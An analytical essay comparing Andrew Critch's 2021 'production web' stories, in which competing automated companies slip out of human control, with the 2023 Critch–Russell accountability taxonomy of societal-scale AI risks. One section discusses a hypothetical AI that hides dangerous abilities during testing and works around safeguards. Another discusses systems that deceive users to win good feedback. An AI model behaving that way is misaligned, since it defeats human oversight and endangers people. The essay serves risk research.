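# How the 2023 Critch–Russell taxonomy of societal-scale AI risks restates the 2021 production-web stories

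## The 2021 production-web stories

The production web is a hypothetical future in which competing companies automate their work until they can supply one another without any people, and then go on producing until the Earth can no longer support human life, though nobody intends that result. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch published several versions of the story in March 2021. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold it in *TASRA* (2023), a paper that sorts the harms AI could do to whole societies by who is accountable for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, includes an adaptation that credits both the 2021 and 2023 versions. Some details of the 2021 stories that look incidental at first matter when judging how much of the 2023 classification restates them.

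On 31 March 2021, Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI. He addressed it to researchers and institutions concerned with existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), especially AI researchers. It followed up his November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, in which he argued for studying situations with many people and many AI systems but gave no concrete account of how such a situation could end in extinction.

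### The terms

Critch calls his stories multipolar, meaning that they involve several superpowers equipped with AI. He calls scenarios with just one such superpower unipolar. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines a multipolar outcome more strictly, as a situation after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in which no single agent controls most of the resources. Critch also distinguishes slow "take-offs", in which AI transforms the world gradually, from fast ones, and his stories include both.

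In November 2020, Critch defined alignment as usually meaning getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. A system that tries to do so has intent alignment, and one that succeeds has impact alignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a system can be well aligned without being perfectly aligned. The definition covers only the system and whoever it serves. He suggested names such as "civilizational alignment" for the separate question of whether the results are good for everyone else.

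The terms "single/single delegation" and "multi/multi delegation" come from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by Critch and the AI researcher David Krueger. Each term gives the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. In single/single delegation, one person or institution delegates tasks to one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions delegate tasks to many systems. An institution counts as single if it is unified enough that an AI system could treat it as one person.

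Critch and Krueger expect single/single arrangements to be short-lived. Once someone can delegate work effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, the makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will want to build their own. They cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms with competing owners, as an example of the trouble that can follow. In the November 2020 post, Critch considered an AI-related operation that the world carries out a million times and that must never lead to extinction. To be even 55% sure of surviving all million instances, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of surviving each, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is about 0.55.

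He wrote that about half of his motivation for that post was a concern that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough for humanity to survive. In the production-web stories, he tries to show how that progress could fall short, though commenters soon disputed whether the stories show this.

### Version 1a: managers first

Version 1a begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows, communications and personal dynamics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then find they can automate nearly all of their jobs by letting the software direct their staff, including resolving conflicts.

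The tools spread through almost every industry and displace managers at various levels, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that are slow to adopt them fall behind, so every firm comes under pressure to automate further. The most automated firms negotiate and close deals faster, and a small economy of trades forms among them. Critch places these firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" firms whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Between them, these firms can make and power whatever they need, so they now form a production web that can operate with no input from outside companies. One member develops an "engineer-assistant" that can, among other things, upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers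 at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Loosely speaking, each company aims to maximize production in its sector. Critch adds that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, trained for productive business practice early in the boom.

Human oversight weakens while life seems to be getting better. The companies sell people an abundance of goods and services at very low prices. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that transactions in human currencies would have left. Board members worry that the companies may be merely appeasing humanity instead of serving it, but they cannot find out. The courts offer no remedy because antitrust law is guided by consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well.

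By the time people are collectively certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep anyone content, and less and less of what they do benefits humanity. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

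The 2021 post covers this last step only briefly, but Critch and Krueger had argued for it the year before. Human bodies need a narrow range of air, water, temperature, radiation and food, while engineers already build machines that run under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet made without regard for people would therefore make it unlivable for them. This is a reason to think that a production web beyond anyone's control would be dangerous, but the story relies on competition to explain why one would form.

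### Three other routes to the same ending

In version 1b, companies automate engineers before managers. Critch printed it as an edited copy of 1a, with additions in bold and deletions struck through, to show how little changes. The new algorithm writes code from engineers' plain-language instructions, the product is a "coding assistant", and it sometimes replaces the chief technology officer. A coding tool does not negotiate, so Critch adds a step in which some companies use it to build automated negotiation software. Later, a company in the web produces a "manager-assistant", which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The text then follows 1a again.

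Version 1c also begins with the automation of managers, but human institutions resist more. Some banks automate to cope with the flow of transactions, and production-web companies take their business there. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries relax their rules to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules or lose significance. When people ask governments to shut the web down, governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

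Version 1c supports Critch's case more than the other variants do because it answers readers who assume that regulators would step in. In the story they do, but competition between countries undoes their work, much as competition between firms undid managers' caution. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, only that they eventually do. His argument depends heavily on that condition. Version 1c describes one way for regulation to fail, and a treaty that kept countries from undercutting each other would stop the story halfway.

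Version 1d compresses the sequence into little more than a year. The main actors are decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which run on software rules and have no managers. On Day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. To encourage trade in GasCoin, it also releases free software that bargains automatically in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build DAOs that search the web for profitable deals, broker them by email and take a cut in GasCoin. Five of these DAOs exist by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60.

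Better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so the DAOs acquire computing power to improve their bargaining. By Day 90 many of them can model human institutions, including the stock market, and infer private information. Anonymous news sites run by DAOs leak true facts about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal, and by Day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Construction of mines and other industrial facilities starts within six months. In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market builds free solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day with 100,000 carpenters, and by the end of the year 100,000 a day as more robots take over. House prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. After lethal drones visit some of the leaders involved, a DAO brokers the abolition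 of nuclear weapons by the start of year two.

Three DAOs then begin to cover the planet with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The closing sentences are nearly the same as those of 1a, with people understanding too late and then running short of land, water and oxygen.

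At 1d's faster pace, slanted news and armed drones look more like a seizure of power than like drift, and a reader could fairly ask whether the story still describes harm that nobody intends. Critch points out that, as in the slower versions, competition selects for the companies or DAOs that produce fastest. This could make self-copying factories more likely with many actors than with one, though he grants that a single actor could build them too.

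### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch explains why the stories end the same way with his concept of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. This is a process involving many agents that tends to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler moves to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front pick the path and the people at the back follow, even though who is at the front can change several times along the way.

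Talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant is sometimes easier than persuading one person alone to stay away. Critch suspects that some paths to extinction are similar, because aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would fail to stop the process and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. He therefore treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of an interaction so that the participants' own choices lead to a good result. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer, and market features such as monopolies, regulation and unions, explain the outcome better than the conduct of particular firms. Such a process can also be benign. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulatory solutions to AI risk,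 which he reads as an attempt to start a protective RAAP.

Critch argues that if a process of this kind is robust, it probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production-web stories, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Firms with faster production processes prosper and slower ones disappear, which favors replacing people with faster machines. If managers are replaced before engineers, the pressure falls on engineers next, and any banks that survive do so by automating. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people in most functions, even without knowing in what order, and can look for ways to weaken the loop.

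The four versions illustrate this claim without testing it, since one author wrote them all and gave them the same ending. Critch suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because they already find the market forces realistic. A reviewer who later commented beneath the post praised it highly but questioned those forces, objecting that a large part of the economy in the stories always makes the most efficient change, when big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could resolve most of this. The objection weakens the case for the timetable more than the case for the direction of change, so long as inefficiency eventually hurts firms.

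### Two accounts of the cause

Critch gives two explanations of what would have caused the outcome if one of the slow stories came true. The agent-focused explanation is that humanity perished through the combined behavior of numerous agents, each of which played a significant part but none of which was primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded people from control of the world and finally from existence. Critch considers the two compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The agent-focused explanation, in which many agents contribute and none is primarily responsible, is worded similarly to the definition that he and Russell later gave one of their classes of harm.

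The remedy in the agent-based account is to give all agents suitably strong preferences against the marginalization and extinction of humanity. In the process-based account, it is to bring competitive pressure down to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch calls both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He admits that the second needs more work, since it is unclear how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what the people involved would have to see before accepting a new arrangement as more cooperative.

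Critch's other example of a harmful RAAP is war. In his "flash war" stories, Countries A and B each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons and deter attack. In one version, the systems automatically retaliate with all-out annihilation, and in the other, people monitor the systems' output and have public instructions to retaliate just as completely. In both, a malfunction in Country A's system starts a war that kills everyone. Both versions depend on the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. Critch accepts that the war could be called an accident and that less error-prone detection would make it less likely, but he argues that the countries' distrust and their lack of any way to de-escalate were also causes.

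The post contains no plan for preventing any of this, and Critch defends the omission by writing that "[b]ad things can happen even if you don't know how to stop them." He believes the problems are tractable but says he doesn't expect to convince readers of that in the post. He complains that researchers who think technically about extinction from AI and those who think technically about agent-agnostic processes are two nearly separate groups. He hopes for more interaction between them, especially from specialists in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who study AI systems that learn by trial and error alongside one another.

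He also credits forerunners, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whose phrase "ascended economy" describes companies that trade among themselves, need no people and slowly lose touch with human values. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined a steel company and a mining-robot company locked into trading with each other, but he thought such loops would form only by accident, because companies come into being to meet human demand. In Critch's account, competitive pressure is a reason for them to form anyway. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed a "structural" perspective for cases in which changing one agent's behavior would barely change the risk. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Critch's nearest forerunner was his own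 work with Krueger, in which they had already sketched autonomous corporations that spread from finance and manufacturing into mining, oil drilling and forestry until they could sustain an economy without people, for which no single human decision-maker would be responsible.

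## The accountability decision tree and its 2020 forerunner

Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, which sketched a self-sustaining machine economy, also contains a decision tree that sorts AI disasters by the part developers played in them. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell use a similarly structured tree to sort a far wider range of harms into six types. They place the production web under diffusion of responsibility.

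### Five questions, six types

The 2023 tree starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society. Critch and Russell contrast this with harm to individuals, but they count individual harms too when enough people suffer them. They find a similar distinction in a draft risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which separates harm to individuals from harm to society and to large systems such as the global supply chain.

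Anyone classifying a case then answers up to five questions about the people who created the technology. A "yes" leads to the next question, and a "no" determines the type.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". Examples are a lab leak, an open-source product that turns out to be addictive, and a research prototype that someone puts to an unforeseen use.
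3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected", which covers technology that was supposed to have a large effect and did damage by mistake.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, willful indifference. The creators were after something else, such as profit or influence, and accepted pollution, mental illness, misinformation or the like as a side effect.
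5. Were they primarily state actors, working on behalf of a government body? If not, the harm is Type 5, criminal weaponization, as in terrorism. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization, which includes war, civil war and law enforcement.

The production web falls under Type 1 at the tree's first question, because many competing companies created its parts. The companies' expectations and intentions don't change this, whereas the type for a single firm would depend on whether it foresaw the damage.

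The order of the questions has odder effects in other cases. Suppose a thief writes an AI program to rob one bank, and it accidentally takes down a country's payment system. The thief meant harm but expected no major effect on society, so the case ends at the second question as "bigger than expected" and never reaches the question about intent.

### Why every case has a place

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineering. In a fault tree analysis, an engineer puts the event to avoid at the root of a tree and tests one condition at each branching point. The condition is usually whether some subsystem is working correctly, but it can be more general, such as the surrounding temperature or whether the system is being tested. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, the leaves together cover every possible failure. The earliest work *TASRA* cites on the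 method is a 1961 Bell Labs study of launch-control safety.

Every question in the 2023 tree branches into "yes" and "no", so the tree covers every case in which the questions have answers. But if five companies each contributed a part and each expected something different, there is no fact about what "the creators" expected, and a question about it has no answer. Critch and Russell raise this problem with an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts the ways AI can become dangerous by cause (for example, on purpose or by mistake) and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. They call his scheme useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share a single intention.

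Types 2 to 6 in *TASRA* presume the same thing, and the first question catches the cases where that presumption fails. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge against the other five types not being exhaustive. Adding "none of the above" makes any list of categories exhaustive, and Type 1 is partly a category of that kind. The production web is therefore guaranteed a place in the tree, but this doesn't show that it has much in common with the other cases classed as Type 1.

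Critch and Russell warn that an exhaustive taxonomy can still be useless. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would classify every harm without teaching anyone anything. They hold that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work, and they say the resulting tree particularly highlights the risks of unanticipated interactions among many AI systems and of deliberate misuse.

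Critch had published the production-web stories two years before the 2023 tree, so the tree did not reveal a new risk in them. When he announced *TASRA* on LessWrong, he wrote that many of the ideas would not be new to readers there, but that he hoped the paper would make a good case to the wider world for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. The tree's value for the production web must therefore lie in the interventions it suggests, or in helping new readers understand an old worry.

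### The tree of 2020

The earlier tree covers only disasters that would end in human extinction, and Critch and Krueger introduced the term *prepotent* for the technology involved. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would unstoppably transform the Earth at least as much as everything humanity has done so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. "Unstoppably" means that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Being able to steer it somewhat does not count as stopping it.

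Prepotence does not require superintelligence. A system might become prepotent by outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers, by copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond, or by persuading nations to hand over control of their resources. Critch and Krueger compare the copying case to a virus that kills a much larger organism, which it can do by getting past the immune system, without being more generally intelligent than its host. They also define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so a whole economy of automated companies can be one prepotent system.

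They call a prepotent technology *misaligned* if it would bring about conditions that the human species cannot survive. Critch used the word much more broadly later that year, treating alignment as a matter of degree.

Four yes-or-no questions about the developers then produce five types of disaster. Like the 2023 tree, this one is designed to be exhaustive. It centers on developers because Critch and Krueger were writing for them. The table lists the five types beside their closest matches in the later paper.

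| Type in Critch and Krueger | What defines it | Closest match in *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No single team was primarily responsible for developing the technology | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| 1b. Unrecognized prepotence | The team failed to see that the technology was or would become prepotent | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| 1c. Unrecognized misalignment | The team failed to see that people could not survive it | Type 3, worse than expected |
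| 1d. Involuntary deployment | The deployment happened without the team's permission | No type of its own |
| 1e. Voluntary deployment | The team knew the danger and permitted the deployment | Type 4, willful indifference; Types 5 and 6, weaponization by criminals and by states |

*TASRA* does not list the 2020 report among its references, so the only evidence that one tree descends from the other is their resemblance and Critch's part in both, but that evidence is strong. Each tree begins with whether one group was primarily responsible, then covers whether that group foresaw the size of the effect and whether it foresaw the danger, and ends with deliberate acts. The remark about Type 1 as a hedge also has a precedent in the 2020 report, where Critch and Krueger suggested uncoordinated development as the better label when a technology's developers are so loosely organized that they share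 no clear view of how powerful or dangerous it will be.

### What changed between the trees

The biggest change is at the root. The 2020 tree covers technology that leaves humanity unable to prevent its own extinction, while the 2023 tree covers any AI technology that harms a society. "Prepotent" accordingly became "major impact", and "misaligned" became "substantial risk to society". The wider scope takes in the 2010 flash crash, which Critch and Krueger had used as a small-scale analogy for what more powerful systems might do. *TASRA* counts it as an actual instance of Type 1, even though people stepped in afterward and reversed the damage.

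The 2023 tree is wider and more relevant to present-day policy, but its questions are vaguer. It sets no threshold for "major" or "substantial", so two careful readers could agree on all the facts about a product and still classify it differently. Prepotence does have a stated threshold, though it would be hard to measure. Critch and Krueger had focused on extinction partly because it is fairly concrete and most people can agree that it matters.

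Critch and Russell also split voluntary deployment. In 2020 this type had three examples: people who don't care whether humanity survives, a military or terrorist organization that hopes to threaten its enemies with the technology, and developers persuaded to deploy it by morally confusing arguments. The people who don't care now have their own type, willful indifference. The armed groups are now divided between state and criminal weaponization. The confused developers have no obvious place in the new taxonomy. They would count as willfully indifferent if they had been convinced that the harm was acceptable, and as weaponizers if they had been convinced that it was desirable.

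Involuntary deployment is the type that disappeared. In one case Critch and Krueger considered, a well-meaning team suspects its technology is both prepotent and misaligned, and runs experiments to learn more about the risks. The technology might get out by mistake, hackers or soldiers might take it, or a running copy might develop the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it. They also included technology already in use that becomes unsurvivable later, for instance because a war has used up the resources people would have needed to withstand it.

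Where that team's case falls in the 2023 tree depends on how one reads the word "expect". The team meant to keep the technology contained, so in one sense they expected no major impact on society, and a theft would then be Type 2, whose examples include a lab leak. In another sense, they expected an enormous impact if the technology got out. On that reading, they are a unified group that expected a major impact and a substantial risk but intended no harm, which makes them willfully indifferent. That type also covers companies that knowingly pollute, and it poorly describes people who were studying a danger to understand it.

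### The machine economy's first classification

Alongside the tree, the 2020 report lists social conditions that would make such disasters more likely: unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, the weakening of human abilities through dependence on AI, and the breakdown of discussion about extinction risk from AI. The self-sustaining machine economy appears under economic displacement, and Critch and Krueger assign it to the "uncoordinated development" leaf of their tree.

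They argue that if automated corporations could sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, humanity would have nothing to offer those corporations in trade and would lose its influence over them. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent. Its resource use and waste would endanger people unless the leading corporations coordinated to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to people's economic contributions. Since nobody in particular would be responsible for deploying this economy, there might be nobody to coordinate safety measures either.

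The report is dated 11 June 2020, more than nine months before Critch posted the production-web stories, so Critch and Russell combined a 2021 narrative with a 2020 classification. The category already included an economy very like the one in the stories. But Critch and Krueger first introduced uncoordinated development with a quite different example. One group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group releases an open-source algorithm at about the same time, and the system learns of the algorithm and uses it to become prepotent. That disaster requires only two groups and one system, and doesn't involve competition to produce goods.

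The history also bears on Critch's hope that exhaustive arguments would help people identify risks. The machine economy came up in the list of social conditions, which Critch and Krueger explicitly describe as non-exhaustive, and the exhaustive tree provided a category for it.

### A benign drone program in criminal hands

To illustrate criminal weaponization (Type 5), Critch and Russell describe a program for piloting delivery drones that someone repurposes to carry explosives. They seem to find the example so obvious that they offer no story for this type. Under the decision tree in *TASRA*, however, the attack is not Type 5, because the question about intent concerns the program's creators, who wanted to deliver parcels. If they expected the program to have little effect on society, the attack is Type 2. If they expected it to change how a whole country shops but foresaw no serious danger,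 it is Type 3. If they foresaw the danger and released the program anyway, it is Type 4.

The example can be defended by treating the criminals as the creators of a new technology, the armed drone program. This is reasonable if they rewrote the software, but much less so if they strapped a bomb to a drone running the original program, because then they created no AI. Even with rewritten software, the same attack has two defensible classifications, one for the company's program and one for the criminals' version. Every harm still has a place in the tree, but that place can depend on which technology the classifier considers.

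*TASRA* proposes a protection that the original developers would build. Critch and Russell's example is a tool that describes pictures in words, whose makers don't want the public to use it to target or study individuals. The makers could attach a simpler program that checks whether a picture is acceptable. A hacker might remove the check, so the makers would also scramble the combined code without changing its behavior. Critch and Russell considered the most rigorous scrambling methods promising but too inefficient to be practical.

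In the tree, Type 5 covers only makers who mean harm, but the discussion of Type 5 is mostly about how innocent makers can keep other people from misusing their work. The discussion is the more useful guide for policy. It also resembles the earlier discussion of involuntary deployment, where Critch and Krueger called for measures to help well-meaning developers recognize and prevent harmful uses of their inventions. A separate leaf for misuse by others would have kept the tree consistent with the discussion.

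### A system that deceives careful makers

Suppose instead that one company builds one powerful system, tests it thoroughly and releases it because the system hid its dangerous abilities during the tests. Critch and Krueger considered this possibility under both unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment. They thought it could happen if developers' selection methods happened to favor systems that hide abilities people would consider dangerous, or if a system capable of social reasoning learned to work around safeguards to pursue its assigned objective. They noted that one could call the second process "intentional deception", but that the general problem exists whether or not anyone attributes intentions to the system.

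*TASRA* discusses deception under Type 3. A system that learns from its user's feedback might get good feedback partly by tricking the user into thinking it is more helpful than it is. The company's case is also Type 3 if the tests persuaded its staff that there was no substantial risk. If the staff thought a substantial risk remained and released the system anyway, without wanting to hurt anyone, the case is Type 4, even though the system did the same thing.

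An AI system is never an accountable party in this tree. Laws, fines and professional standards apply to people and institutions, and a classification that let a company blame its software would be a bad basis for regulation. Critch and Krueger had also chosen to treat humans as responsible for the systems they delegate tasks to.

The decision tree has no separate leaf for misalignment, the subject of most earlier research on extinction from AI. Type 3 may therefore include both a system that conceals its capabilities and a popular product whose makers chose a poor measure of success. Better user surveys might fix the product but would do little about the concealment. The tree helps identify who should have acted, but readers need a different one to find out what went wrong inside the system.

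Accountability also becomes harder to trace when AI systems build other AI systems. In a footnote, Critch and Krueger imagined a System A that builds a System B, which then makes the Earth unsurvivable. They asked whether System A brought that about, but left the question open. The question matters for the production web, where one company's engineering software upgrades the management software that other companies use.

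### Where other classifications would put the production web

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose 2019 article Critch and Russell cite when they introduce Type 1, distinguish risks from accidents, misuse and structure. The production web belongs under structure, since changing one company's behavior would barely change the outcome. Types 2 and 3 roughly fit as accidents, and Types 5 and 6 as misuse. Type 4, willful indifference, is harder to place, because a firm that knowingly pollutes has had no accident and may be using its technology as its customers wish. One can also look for structural causes behind an accident or a misuse, whereas the 2023 tree assigns each technology to a single type.

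*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, divides these risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The production web fits best under AI races, because competition pushes its companies to hand control to machines. That category is based on the cause of the problem, whereas "diffusion of responsibility" in *TASRA* is based on the absence of anyone to blame. The rogue AIs category also covers the deceptive system, which has no category of its own in *TASRA*.

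The broadest comparison comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page gives lower figures of more than 1,600 risks and more than 65 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by its origins and by the harm involved. The first classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. They developed it from Yampolskiy's scheme, which Critch and Russell had found non-exhaustive, and gave each heading an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The second classification sorts the harms into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

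Slattery and colleagues assign the risks in *TASRA* to only four of their 24 subdomains: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. The average document in their collection covers eight. The low count is compatible with an exhaustive taxonomy, because a tree can have a place for every harm without mentioning privacy or discrimination by name, and the coders worked from the text of each document. They also assigned each risk only to its most relevant subdomain, so they did not code the misinformation and pollution in the description of Type 4 separately.

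Their tables code the paper as a whole, but the subdomain descriptions make some of the matches clear. They cite the paper under weapons and mass harm for terrorism, under competitive dynamics for knowingly accepted side effects, and under lack of capability or robustness for lab leaks and addictive products. That leaves governance failure as the most likely place for Type 1, which includes the production web. The description of governance failure begins with the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when AI systems do damage.

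The subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones is not among the four subdomains, though it includes the paper by Hendrycks and his co-authors. That subdomain's absence agrees with the result of the deceptive-system case. The tree's focus on human accountability did not stop Slattery and colleagues from recording AI systems, as well as humans, as causes of the risks in *TASRA*.

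*TASRA*'s absence from the multi-agent risks subdomain is more surprising, because Critch and Russell present interactions among many AI systems as one of the two things their tree reveals. That subdomain covers harms from incentives and selection pressures among interacting systems, which nearly describes the production web. The competitive dynamics subdomain fits less well, because it concerns rivals racing to develop and release AI, and most of the rivals in the story are construction firms, utilities and other businesses that only use it. Only 7% of the documents in the database include any multi-agent risk. Someone who searched that category for the production web would not find the paper that named it as a societal-scale risk.

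## What the 2023 version of the story keeps and changes

Critch and Russell tell the production-web story once in *TASRA*, as Story 1b, the second of their two stories about diffusion of responsibility. It follows version 1a from 2021 most closely, often in the same words. AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into management assistants. Managers automate their own jobs, and software engineering follows. Machines can soon do most human work faster and more cheaply, and quality of life rises. Firms that insist on keeping human workers fail. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until a group of them can keep operating without input from anyone else. At some point that the characters can't easily identify, the arrangement starts to do more harm than good.

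| Passage | 2021 versions | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening invention | Language processing combined with planning (code-writing software in 1b, bargaining software in 1d) | Language processing combined with planning |
| First product | Management assistants in 1a and 1c | Management assistants |
| Competition | Firms that are slow to automate fall behind | The same, plus firms that hold out for human workers and fail |
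| Living standards | Plentiful cheap goods and services | The same, plus an explicit rise in quality of life |
| Closed circle of industries | Materials, real estate, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing supply one another | Essentially the same circle |
| Money | Digital currencies replace banks in 1a; some banks automate in 1c | Dropped |
| Antitrust law | Courts cannot act because consumers are doing well | Dropped |
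| Companies' objective | "Maximizing production" | A mixture of profit, size, market share and status |
| Turning point | Not marked | An explicit "inflection point" |
| Boards of directors | Unsure whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity" | The same |
| Ending | Land, water and oxygen run out and everyone dies | The same resources run down, and people must decide whether and how to shut the web down |
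| Presentation | Four parallel versions and the RAAP concept | One version and a four-step summary |

Most of the cuts concern how institutions fail. In version 1a, auditors and courts failed because of digital currencies and antitrust law. Both details are fairly technical, and the second is specific to certain legal systems, so a general paper is about as readable without them, but readers of the 2023 version learn less about why oversight fell short. The main event of version 1c, a race between countries to relax their rules, partly survives outside the story, in Critch and Russell's discussion of regulation. They warn that rules without wide adoption may determine only where harmful algorithms run, not whether they run.

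*TASRA* drops the fast version (1d) completely, including its free yachts, armed drones and self-copying factories. That makes Story 1b a better fit for diffusion of responsibility, since 1d looked rather like a seizure of power. Dropping the parallel versions is a bigger loss, because Critch wrote them to show that the outcome did not depend on whether managers or engineers lost their jobs first, or on what the banks did. *TASRA* gives a single order of events, so a new reader could reasonably suppose that the order matters.

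The 2023 version improves the story by adding firms that insist on keeping human workers. In 2021, Critch mostly asserted that slow adopters fell behind, and a skeptical reader could ask why decent employers wouldn't refuse to automate. In 2023 some do refuse, and they go out of business because their fully automated competitors charge less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* develops the point with a chief executive who insists on human approval for major decisions, watches competitors close deals in minutes while her company takes hours, and then faces a shareholder revolt. The argument is strongest for goods that people buy on price, such as steel, and weaker for anything they would pay extra to get from another person, though a restaurant with human waiters wouldn't stop a production web from forming elsewhere.

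The benefits in the first half of the story are real, not part of a long deception by the companies. This was easy to miss in the 2021 stories, and the "inflection point" makes it explicit, though it is mostly a narrator's device. In calculus, a curve can still be rising at an inflection point, where only its bend changes. Similarly, people in the story would see living standards at their highest ever and have little reason to worry.

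### The companies' objective

In 2021 Critch loosely described each company's objective as maximizing production in its sector. In the 2023 version, the objective is an ill-defined mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the companies' software learned by imitating human business leaders.

Developers of software that learns by imitation collect examples of situations and of what people did in them, then adjust the software until it makes similar choices. The software also picks up whatever goals those people were pursuing. Nobody writes down these goals or their proportions, so the mixture is vague. Learning by imitation also makes the story easier to believe. An executive who wants profit, growth and prestige is familiar, so nobody has to explain why a board of directors would install software that pursues only output.

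The change also makes the danger depend more on the closed circle of industries than it did in the 2021 stories. A company that maximizes production could keep making steel forever without customers, but a profitable company needs buyers. While most buyers are people, it has a reason to keep people alive and solvent, and that reason disappears only when companies can sell to one another instead. Companies would also have a motive to compete even if none risked going under, because one can gain market share only if another loses it.

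Social status is the odd item in the mixture. Business leaders get much of it from other people, so software that copied them well might also copy their habit of obeying the law and the caution that comes with wanting a good reputation. One can reply that these leaders made their decisions when employees, customers and voters were all human, so those decisions would contain few clues about how to behave once none of those people mattered to the business. But that only makes the software's later conduct hard to predict. It doesn't show that the software would be destructive.

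The 2023 version also changes how the story describes the companies' objectives. In version 1a, from 2021, Critch described them loosely, then added "However" and wrote that the companies' "true objectives are actually" large, opaque networks of parameters. A reader might well conclude that the companies secretly pursue something other than production. In the 2023 version, the objectives "are implemented as" such networks, so the network is simply where the software stores what it learned. Commenters on the 2021 post had taken the older sentence as an admission that the companies were misaligned. The new wording gives that reading less support, though it may not answer the commenters.

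### The ending

All four versions from 2021 end with the loss of land, water and oxygen "until humans can no longer survive." In the 2023 version, the same resources dwindle fast enough to threaten human existence, but extinction is only one of several possible outcomes. The story stops at a collective decision about when and how to shut the production web down by force. At best, people organize a shutdown and then live through decades of economic dislocation. At worst, they end up in a military conflict with the automated companies, or die before they can mount a joint defense.

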